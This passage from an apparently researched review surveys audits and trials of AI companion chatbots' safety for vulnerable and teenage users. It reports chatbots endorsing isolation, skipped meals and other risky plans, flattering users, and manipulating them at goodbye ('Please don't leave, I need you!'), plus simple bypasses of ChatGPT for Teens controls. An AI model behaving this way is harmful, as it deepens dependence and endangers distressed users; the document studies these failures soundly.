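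The audit also cannot identify which part of a product failed. The paper calls the companion apps' harm "structural" but acknowledges that the cause could be the instructions, the training, the design or some other control. A company could not tell from the results whether to change its model or rewrite its characters.

### Explicit warnings and quieter ones

Juneja and Lomidze reached a more favourable result for Replika on suicide in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They simulated nine users with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. Each user first spent about 40 turns getting to know Replika, then went through nine risky scenarios. Their model judge labelled 15.2% of the 1,674 replies harmful. Without the opening small talk, the rate works out at about 18%.

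| Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| User thinks others would be better off without them | 0% |
| User feels hopeless and wonders if anyone would miss them | 6.2% |
| Depressed user wants to withdraw from other people | 46.9% |
| Traumatised user drinks every night to cope | 56.2% |
| User with an eating disorder vows to skip meals | 56.2% |
| User with an eating disorder plans extreme exercise after eating | 62.5% |

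Replika handled users' suicidal thoughts fairly well but most other problems badly. It told a withdrawn user, "You don't need anyone else." About nine in ten of its replies were supportive or echoed the user, and fewer than one in twenty changed the subject or set a boundary. When users said they intended to do something risky, 71.8% of its supportive replies were harmful.

The two audits don't flatly contradict each other on suicide, because none of Juneja and Lomidze's scenarios included a suicide plan, which is where Replika did worst in MIRROR-Eval. But even without a plan, Replika averaged 6.0 red flags in 20 replies in MIRROR-Eval. That figure may be high partly because the MIRROR-Eval judge could flag one reply several times and counted milder faults, such as playing down the user's distress. Replika may also have changed between the audits. The scenario results in the table are also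 imprecise, because each is based on only about 32 replies.

Juneja and Lomidze checked their judge's safety labels against a human's, and the two agreed on 86.8% of 250 exchanges. That is good agreement, but it leaves room for error when only 15% of Replika's replies are harmful. They then repeated the audit on Character.AI with two ordinary romantic partner characters, avoiding those with names like "Toxic Girlfriend". The judge labelled 35.7% of those replies harmful, more than twice Replika's rate.

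A psychiatrist's smaller test also suggests that chatbots respond best to explicit warning signs. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers, each of whom asked ten therapy or companion chatbots to support two bad ideas. All ten chatbots opposed a boy's plan to try cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school. But nine endorsed a depressed girl's wish to spend a month in her room speaking only to her AI friends, and some called it "mature" or "bold". Three supported her when she talked of joining those friends "in eternity", apparently missing the reference to suicide.

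Clark reports 19 endorsements out of 60, although the paper's tables add up to 20. The two companion products, Nomi and Replika, together endorsed seven or eight of the 12 ideas put to them. ChatGPT and Gemini each endorsed one, probably the month alone in the first scenario. One person chose the chatbots, played the teenagers and scored the replies. That person also pressed the chatbots for a clear answer while praising them for their help. The results are therefore more useful as examples of what can go wrong than as estimates of how often it does.

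Clark also noticed that age checks were weak. The companion and role-play products asked users to confirm at sign-up that they were 18 or over, but all of them kept talking to a user who later said they were much younger.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) had a stronger design for comparing types of product. One researcher posed as teenagers dealing with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use in 75 conversations with 15 companion chatbots and ten general assistants. Two paediatricians then scored the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. General assistants responded appropriately far more often than companion chatbots in this study, which JCOTS cites.

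The companion chatbots gave a specific resource, such as a hotline, in 11.1% of conversations, and the assistants in 73.3%. The paediatricians also gave the top rating for empathy to 42.2% of the companion chatbots' conversations and 93.3% of the assistants'. This is surprising because these products are sold as companions. In MIRROR-Eval, companion apps also showed only 60% as much non-judgemental listening as general assistants before the user had a plan. These results make it hard for a company to argue that better crisis replies would make its chatbot less warm.

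Only seven of the 15 companion platforms had a published policy on self-harm content, compared with all ten general assistants. Brewster and colleagues had only three conversations with each chatbot, so they can compare the two groups but not rank individual products.

### Platforms with thousands of characters

The largest audit of Character.AI's many smaller rivals is *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025), which tested characters on 16 platforms with 5,000 risky questions. The questions covered 16 subjects, including fraud, dangerous information and adult content. On each platform, the researchers put 50 questions to each of 100 popular characters and 100 others. They started a new chat for every question, so the audit did not test longer conversations.

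A model judge rated 65.1% of the companion platforms' answers unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general models. The share of unsafe answers ranged from about 39% on LoveScape to about 80% on Joyland, and it was below 25% for every general model.

This gap has several causes. The researchers questioned the general models directly, without assigning them characters, while the platforms add a character and often retrain the model to be less restricted. Testing the general models with the same characters would have shown how much of the gap comes from role-play. Wei and colleagues also point out that fiction needs villains, so an unsafe answer in a story is not always harmful. However, a workable guide to fraud is just as usable when it comes from a fictional character.

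Safety depended on the character, even within a single platform. Villains and criminals were among the least safe, and characters in conventional jobs were safer. On 13 of the 16 platforms, popular characters gave more unsafe answers than the others, although the difference was statistically significant on only eight. If users prefer less safe characters, a platform that removes them may lose users.

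The researchers trained a model to identify less safe characters, with an F1 score of 0.81. A platform could use it to warn users or check a character before publishing it, instead of relying on a filter to catch each unsafe reply. Filters evidently miss a lot, since characters that were not supposed to produce adult content did so for 46% of the questions that asked for it.

The audit provides less evidence about companionship because it excluded products such as Replika that offer one long-term companion, and because a single question can't reveal jealousy or emotional overreliance.

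### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

Few audits can show what a safety feature changes, because testing usually starts after the feature is introduced. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, was already testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts when OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The institute reran the same prompts from 25 August to 28 September, and used more than 4,000 prompts in total.

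ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to people aged 13 to 17. The institute rated it an "unacceptable risk", although some of its protections worked.

| What OpenAI promised | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| No romantic or sexual role-play | ChatGPT refused every direct request, but played along with questions such as "Are you cheating on me?" |
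| No first-person violent role-play | ChatGPT announced a limit and then continued the scene |
| No implied feelings or emotional dependence | Replies were mostly the same as before the launch |
| Break reminders | Two in nearly 2,000 prompts |
| Quiet hours set by a parent | The app closed, but changing the device's time zone reopened it |
| Study sessions set by a parent | Deleting a short tag from the message switched them off |
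| Detection of teenagers on adult accounts | None in about 1,000 prompts over seven days |

Both break reminders appeared in single chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread nearly 400 prompts over several chats in three hours saw none. A teenager who starts a new chat for each subject could therefore spend the whole evening on ChatGPT without a reminder.

To test how the chatbots handle crises, the institute wrote 390 prompts about mental health. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, and testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

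| Share of replies that… | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| suggested a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to only about six prompts and could easily be due to chance. About 20 fewer replies named a hotline, but the change varied by topic. The share naming one fell from 63% to 3% on depression and rose from 4% to 58% on drug use. OpenAI may have decided that a trusted adult is a better first step than a hotline for a teenager with depression. The fall from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm is harder to justify.

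Before the launch, nearly every reply to these 201 prompts contained a question, typically to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. OpenAI may have cut the questions to make ChatGPT less engaging and reduce users' attachment to it. If so, the change also weakened the crisis protocol. Replies also became shorter but harder to read, with the reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

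The institute's reviewers nevertheless judged much of the advice clinically sound. For instance, ChatGPT refused to help a girl hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother and repeatedly told her to see a doctor.

Using the same prompts twice is an advantage over the other audits, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the teen settings. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the institute didn't measure how consistently its testers scored replies.

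### What linked parents were told

The linked parents received four notifications during weeks of crisis testing. Two came before the launch, for an account that had sent 541 prompts calling for a crisis resource. The first serious disclosure preceded one of these notifications by three hours and the other by three days. The remaining two came after the launch, for an account that had sent 251 such prompts, and each arrived within an hour of testing on the subject.

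The messages were brief. One told the parent that a prompt from their child "may be related to suicide or self-harm", and another mentioned disordered eating. Neither notification sent after the launch gave the time of the conversation, and ChatGPT sent no more as the tester continued to discuss the same subjects. A parent could not tell from the message how recent the danger was or how long it had lasted.

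The institute also tested how long a conversation must last to trigger an alert. Its testers used more than a dozen new accounts to pose as four teenagers who talked openly about a crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert.

When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the findings, it told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. OpenAI then added this to its help pages. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, and still held that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations.

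OpenAI's explanation accounts for some of the missing alerts, but the institute does not say how many. The accounts that produced alerts after the launch were also paid, while the new ones that produced none were free. To test the institute's explanation properly, someone would need to link several accounts for a few weeks, use them only for homework, and then disclose a crisis.

Under either explanation, parents who link an account because they are worried about their child that night will get no alert during the first three hours. OpenAI's help pages did not mention this until the institute's audit. By contrast, in the institute's tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

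### Have products improved since 2025?

Ratings are a poor guide to whether a chatbot has become safer. In October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "high risk" but credited it with better safeguards. A November assessment by Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but still missed other mental health conditions. The institute added tougher tests before the 2026 rating of "unacceptable" and warns against comparing it with the October rating, so the lower rating does not necessarily mean that safety declined.

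In the conversations that Brewster and colleagues analysed in the first half of 2025, companion chatbots gave a crisis referral 11.1% of the time and general assistants 73.3%. In MIRROR-Eval, a year later, companion chatbots averaged about 12% over both stages and general assistants about 90%. The studies used different products, problems and lengths of conversation, so the comparison is rough and the rise for general assistants may not be real. But there is no sign that companion chatbots are catching up, even though they had 20 turns in MIRROR-Eval to mention a hotline once.

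Some changes would not appear in these figures. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s may have protected more children than any improvement in its replies, but a tester using an adult account can't measure the ban's effect. Repeating one fixed set of conversations on the same products every few months would show much more clearly than another audit with a new method whether the products are getting safer.

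### Safer companions or different products

The general assistants' results show that a chatbot can respond well to a lonely person in crisis. In MIRROR-Eval, GPT-5.5 and Claude received the same opening message from the 13-year-old as the other products. Both expressed concern and asked directly whether she was thinking of hurting herself.

But these assistants were not playing a boyfriend or a best friend. A companion has to follow its safety training while staying in character, often with a user who has spent months shaping that character. The best models had low failure rates when they played companions on CompanionEval, which suggests that models can follow their safety training while role-playing, although those conversations lasted at most seven turns.

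Company choices probably explain more than product type does. Grok, a general assistant, did about as badly as Replika, though its maker, xAI, also sells AI companions within the same product (Common Sense Media, 2026). An informative next test would run the MIRROR-Eval scripts on GPT-5.5 or Claude with instructions to act as a devoted partner and several weeks of shared history.

Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* reports that AI therapy apps are often no safer than general assistants, but that apps that include licensed professionals are safer. Hiring professionals would be expensive for a companion company with millions of users who pay nothing.

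Even general assistants are a poor model for how companion apps should handle attachment. When testers described a threatening stranger or an aggressive brother, ChatGPT for Teens reliably told them to talk to a trusted adult. It rarely did so when the worry was their relationship with ChatGPT. One tester wrote that friends had complained about how much the tester talked to it. ChatGPT acknowledged the friends' concern and then added, "You don't have to stop talking to me", exactly as it had before the launch.

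## Controlled experiments with people

If heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier than light users, the chatbots may be isolating them, or lonely people may chat more. It is hard to tell which from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But another factor, such as a divorce, could have caused both the chatting and the unhappiness.

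When researchers randomly assign who gets a chatbot, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers assigned. If some people in the chatbot group choose to chat for an hour a day, comparing them with lighter users is no better evidence of cause than a survey, because heavier and lighter users may have differed from the start.

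Some trials compare using a chatbot with doing something else, which is relevant to the effects of a ban. Others give everyone a chatbot and vary its design, which is closer to testing a safety feature.

### Using a chatbot or doing something else

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Both groups typed alone at a screen, so the main difference between them was the companion chatbot. The 155 people who finished the study did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week and sent screenshots as proof.

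The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (which includes satisfaction with friends, family and community) or how they thought the task had affected their relationships. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group wanted company and support more than the word-game group did, averaging about 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5. The difference was gone by day 21.

The word games were more habit-forming than Replika. Four weeks after the study, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, compared with 22% of the Replika users who had kept chatting. This is evidence against the idea that the average person forms a habit after three weeks of Replika. But these participants had not sought out a companion, and the researchers had asked them not to tell it anything sensitive. The survey could also miss a rare harm, because if one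 user in fifty developed a harmful habit, that would be about one person among the 65 Replika users who answered.

The study was also too small to rule out modest effects on loneliness. A simple trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's scores vary). With 77 or 78 people per group, the smallest difference with that chance of detection is about 0.45 SD, which would move an average person past about two-thirds of the others.

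Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign how humanlike participants found it.

The result of such a trial depends heavily on what the comparison group does. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments, some by De Freitas, in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The conversations gave relief each day for a week, but the relief did not build up. In another trial, texting a chatbot daily reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. If these results hold more widely, a ban on companion chatbots would help users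 who replaced the chatbot with a new friend but might hurt those who replaced it with YouTube.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group, enough to make an average person less lonely than about 54% of the others. That group also had more in-person contact (0.18 SD), but its general well-being did not change significantly.

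Two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. This figure is less reliable because 76% of the 14-day group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group, so the respondents in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

The participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI, but people who talk to a companion chatbot because they have nobody else cannot do that. Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI in return for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

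### Voice and subject

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal prompts (such as what the user was grateful for), non-personal prompts (such as history and technology) or a free choice of subject.

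The clearest randomised effect is on how long people used ChatGPT each day. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Daily use was therefore 42% longer with the engaging voice than with text, though the difference was less than two minutes.

The effects on well-being are harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for daily time spent with the chatbot, both voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group (regression coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one). They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.07 and −0.11). People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (0.03), but less dependent (−0.06).

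Adjusting for daily time weakens the benefit of random assignment, because whether people were assigned text or a voice affected how long they chatted. Six minutes a day was typical for people who spoke to the engaging voice, but people who typed to ChatGPT for that long were unusually keen for the text group. If keen users tend to do worse for other reasons, this adjustment makes text look worse than it is. A company choosing between voices would need to know each voice's total effect, including any harm from the extra minutes.

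The trial's most worrying findings are correlations with heavy use. People who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier (0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and were more dependent on the chatbot (0.10). But the trial did not assign people to chat longer, so other factors could explain these correlations. For example, a breakup in the second week might have led a participant both to chat more and to feel lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

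Fang and colleagues also used a language model to classify ChatGPT's messages. It classified 14.2% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring users' boundaries, compared with 3.2% of text messages. Yet in the adjusted results, people who heard that voice did no worse than text users. Most laboratory tests and audits rely on counts of bad replies, which may therefore poorly predict how ordinary users fare, at least over four weeks.

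### How warm the chatbot is

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a limit on warmth. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday.

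To control the chatbot's warmth, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's activations (the values it computes on the way to a reply):

new activation = original activation + λ × steering vector

They trained the vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. They then assigned each participant to one of five values of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm, with jokes and claims to have feelings). At 0 the model behaved as usual. In tests, users' requests for a change of manner had little effect on steered models but did change the behavior of models that had only written instructions.

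| Outcome | Relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

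The points are on scales from 0 to 100, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Warmth clearly made people more attached. It did not detectably change their emotional or social health, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but small average effects over a month. A company that made its companion less warm could therefore expect its users to be less attached, but not necessarily healthier.

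Reducing the chatbot's warmth from a λ of 1 to 0.5 could make users more attached. Attachment peaked at about 0.5 because many people found the warmest model off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their model at 0.28, fairly close to the peak. People who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study were also more likely to feel worse afterwards if they had used the coldest model (15.8%, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other models).

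Kirk and colleagues also found a worrying pattern in 23.0% of participants, who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern comes from participants' ratings and is not a diagnosis of dependence. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial cannot separate the effect of warmth from that of flattery.

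The same trial gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. They noticed the memory, but it had little effect on their attachment. The trial therefore gives little support to Frances and Noorily's argument that memory deepens dependence, although the chatbot had only a month of short chats to remember.

People assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to debate British policy (−0.06 SD). Most companion users talk about personal matters, so this result may be a more important warning than those on warmth, but the effect is very small.

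### When the chatbot doesn't want to say goodbye

Some companion chatbots respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model chat briefly with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively 59.0% of the time, Talkie 57.0%, Replika 31.0%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did, which suggests that companion apps can be built without this behavior.

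The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Further messages | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
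|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70.0 |

Promising people one more thing kept them chatting longest, increasing their time by about 1.0 standard deviation, and did not make them more inclined to give up the app. A company that cared only about retention would therefore choose this tactic over jealousy or pleading. People stayed out of curiosity and did not expect to enjoy the conversation more. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the tactic worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat.

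These effects on behaviour are large, but an extra minute and a half of chat is not much of a harm in itself. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the user said again that they wanted to leave, so some of the extra messages were only repeated attempts to end the chat.

Banning manipulative replies to goodbyes would probably save users little time. In three sets of conversations with other chatbots, people said goodbye in 11.5–23.2% of chats. Across the five apps that used manipulation, an average of 37.4% of goodbyes got a manipulative reply. If the same share did in those other chats, and each reply added 26–82 seconds, the average conversation would be about one to seven seconds longer.

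The greater danger may be that pleading makes users feel responsible for the chatbot. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of people who had dated AI companions, one participant's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. De Freitas's review predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are already attached to their companion. The goodbye experiments can't test this, because no participant had chatted with Jessie for more than 15 minutes.

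### The dispute over disclosure reminders

Lawmakers in New York and California expect people to grow less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it cannot feel anything for them, so both states require regular reminders that it is not human.

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, dispute this in an opinion paper from February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they raise three objections:

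- Users already know that their companion is not human, and become attached anyway.
- People may confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge or tease them. Confiding brings them closer to it, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment.
- A reminder may deepen distress. An isolated person may feel even more alone on hearing that their one source of support is not a person. In the worst case, a user may want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message before suicide.

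The two researchers argue from related evidence and did not run a trial of reminders. Some of their objections have more support than others.

An experiment on political persuasion supports the claim that users already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Some saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and others saw none. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 with the label and 12.6 without it. The label also did not make people feel meaningfully colder towards the chatbot. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

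In this experiment, participants had a conversation of only two to six turns with a chatbot they weren't attached to, so it can't show how a repeated notice affects someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

The evidence that reminders would encourage people to confide is weaker. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants were fairly comfortable sharing personal thoughts whether the model was warm or cold (an average of 68.2 out of 100), so people will evidently open up to a chatbot that does not act like a friend. But every participant knew it was an AI, so the trial cannot show whether reminding them would make them confide more.

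The objection about distress concerns the most serious harm but has the least direct evidence. A person's final message can show that they wanted to join a chatbot, but not whether a reminder would have strengthened or weakened that wish.

The lawmakers' reasoning has some basis, because users can know that a chatbot is an AI and still be wrong about it. Fang and colleagues found that people who thought the chatbot shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it, although this is a correlation. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, using a relationship-seeking model for a month raised belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. The notice "I am an AI" does not contradict a user's belief that the AI loves them. A notice that the program has no feelings might contradict that belief, but it would probably also hurt users more.

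Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included changing their minds and hiding that aim. Support for the policy then rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as with the label alone, and people felt about five points colder towards the chatbot. A companion app could similarly tell users that the company earns more when they stay attached. Unlike the AI label, this would tell some users something they didn't know, but nobody appears to have tested it on companion users.

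### Break reminders and session limits

No published trial appears to show whether disclosure reminders, break reminders or session limits reduce harm to companion users. Companies and legislatures have adopted these features because they seem sensible and are cheap to add.

The indirect evidence on time limits is mixed. Heavy users in Fang and colleagues' study did worse, which would favour a limit if the extra time were the cause. But in Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping. Loneliness fell more among those who had held their ChatGPT accounts for longer. If companion users are similar, how long someone has had a companion may matter more than the length of a session, and a timer only limits the latter.

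### The trial that would settle it

A useful trial of disclosure reminders would recruit adults who already have a companion and randomly assign them to one of four versions of the app:

1. no reminders
2. the standard notice that the companion is an AI
3. the same notice, held back until an emotional conversation is over
4. a notice about how the company makes money from the relationship

A good trial of a safety feature would run for at least six months, since attachment can take longer than four weeks to develop. Researchers independent of the company would survey users outside the app about loneliness, sleep, time with other people and suicidal thoughts. Counting worrying messages within the app would be misleading, because a reminder that made users stop confiding would look like a success. The researchers would also have to follow people who quit or moved to another app, since the harm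 could continue elsewhere, and count them in the group they were first assigned to.

The number of participants needed depends on how common the outcome is. These estimates are for an 80% chance of detecting the effect when comparing two groups, and the event rates are illustrative.

| Outcome | Effect to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness score | 0.1 SD | about 1,600 |
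| An event that happens to 1 in 200 users a year | A fall of one-fifth | about 70,000 |
| An event that happens to 1 in 10,000 users a year | A fall of one-fifth | about 3.5 million |

A university could run the trial measuring loneliness, but only a large company could run one big enough to detect a change in suicide attempts. Even the largest company would struggle to detect a change in deaths. Because a company would be testing whether its own product harms people, it would need to publish its plan in advance and give outsiders the data.

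Minors are harder to study than adults because their parents normally have to consent. Parents who agree to a trial know that their child uses a companion chatbot and are probably more involved than most. The trial would miss children who use one in secret or who signed up with a false age. It would also be hard to justify giving a 14-year-old a version without protections just for comparison. Researchers could instead compare two kinds of reminder, or introduce a new feature to randomly chosen groups a few months apart.

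People in crisis are even harder to study. A trial that excludes them cannot test the claim that reminders deepen distress in the people most at risk, but researchers who include them must step in when someone is in danger, which may prevent the outcome they are trying to measure.

Researchers could get around this by randomising moments instead of people. Each time a reminder is due during an emotional conversation, the app would randomly either show it or wait an hour, and then ask the user how they feel. Every user would get the reminders, a crisis protocol would run throughout, and an independent board could stop the trial if the immediate reminders made people feel worse. The trial could show within weeks whether a badly timed reminder hurts users, but not whether a year of reminders makes them less dependent.

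## What happened when companies changed live products

Since 2023, several companies have changed companion products that millions of people were already using. Researchers didn't arrange these changes, but they can study them as natural experiments by comparing people before and after a change, or people it affected with people it didn't. Unlike short trials with new users, these studies can include people who have had a companion for months or years.

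Natural experiments are harder to interpret than trials because companies often change several things at once and mostly measure what happens inside the app. If a company stops under-18s from chatting, the number of under-18s who mention suicide to its chatbots falls to zero, even if just as many of them are suicidal.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

In January 2023, Vice reported complaints from Replika users that the chatbot made unwanted sexual advances. On 2 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It said the app had no real age check and that its replies could harm children and emotionally fragile adults.

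Within days, users in many countries found that their companions refused erotic role-play, which some of them had paid for. The Italian order did not require this change. It applied only in Italy and was issued mainly because children could access the app. Removing sexual content for everyone made the app less risky for children who still got access, but it also took away a feature that some adults had chosen.

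After an app update, some Replika users were so distressed that the moderators of its Reddit forum posted suicide prevention resources. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), using forum posts and experiments. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In a separate survey, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

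Luka had restricted one kind of content, but users experienced the change as the loss of a partner. A filter can therefore disrupt an attachment even if it isn't designed to. However, people who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached than most users, and the study did not measure benefits. Users who stopped receiving unwanted advances had little reason to post about it, and children who never saw a sexual message because of the filter would not have known that it had protected them.

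In late March 2023, Luka partly reversed the change. Only people who had joined before 1 February could return to the version from the end of January. Luka could have learned a lot by comparing those who went back with those who stayed on the filtered version, although the two groups would have differed from the start because users chose which version to use.

In 2025, two years after the removal, the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million, partly because it thought the company still hadn't fixed the inadequate age checks that had prompted the order.

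### Character.AI's changes for under-18s

Character.AI made its changes in stages, beginning soon after the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company in October 2024.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | A separate model and stricter filters for teenagers |
| By October 2025 | Activity reports for parents, fewer characters, less romantic conversation and notices about time spent |
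| 29 October 2025 | A limit of two hours' chat a day for under-18s, due to shrink over the following weeks |
| By 25 November 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s, with Stories as one of the replacements |
| 2026 | More help for users who mention self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations, and a way to block other users |

Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TechCrunch that the early measures had lost the company much of its under-18 user base and that he expected the ban to be just as unpopular, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. By then, about 10% of the platform's roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, and Anand said that share had declined.

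If Anand is right, the milder features had already acted as a partial ban by driving some teenagers away. But because Character.AI introduced several of them within a few months, nobody outside the company can tell whether teenagers left because of the filters, the loss of romance or the reports to their parents. This matters for other companies because a filter that drives teenagers away has a different effect from one that protects those who stay.

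The ban left other features in place, including Stories, which the Kentucky Attorney General stressed in a complaint against Character.AI. The complaint also alleged that the platform had no parental controls, although the company gave parents activity reports.

Some teenagers grieved for days over the ban, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*, while others hoped it would end what they called an addiction, according to *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*. No published study seems to have measured whether those who moved to Stories slept better, saw more of their friends or lost interest.

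### Evasion, displacement and errors in age checks

According to a quotation posted by a forum user called XLE, Anand also said that the under-18 user base shrank in 2025 "because those users went into other platforms, which are not as safe".

This admission suggests that Character.AI's safety features may have put some children in more danger, but it is weak evidence. A company can see that someone has stopped logging in, but not usually where they went, and Anand doesn't explain in the quotation how he knew. A chief executive also has a reason to call competitors less safe. Even if the statement is true, it doesn't include the share of users who moved or the relative risk of the new platforms, both of which are needed to estimate total harm.

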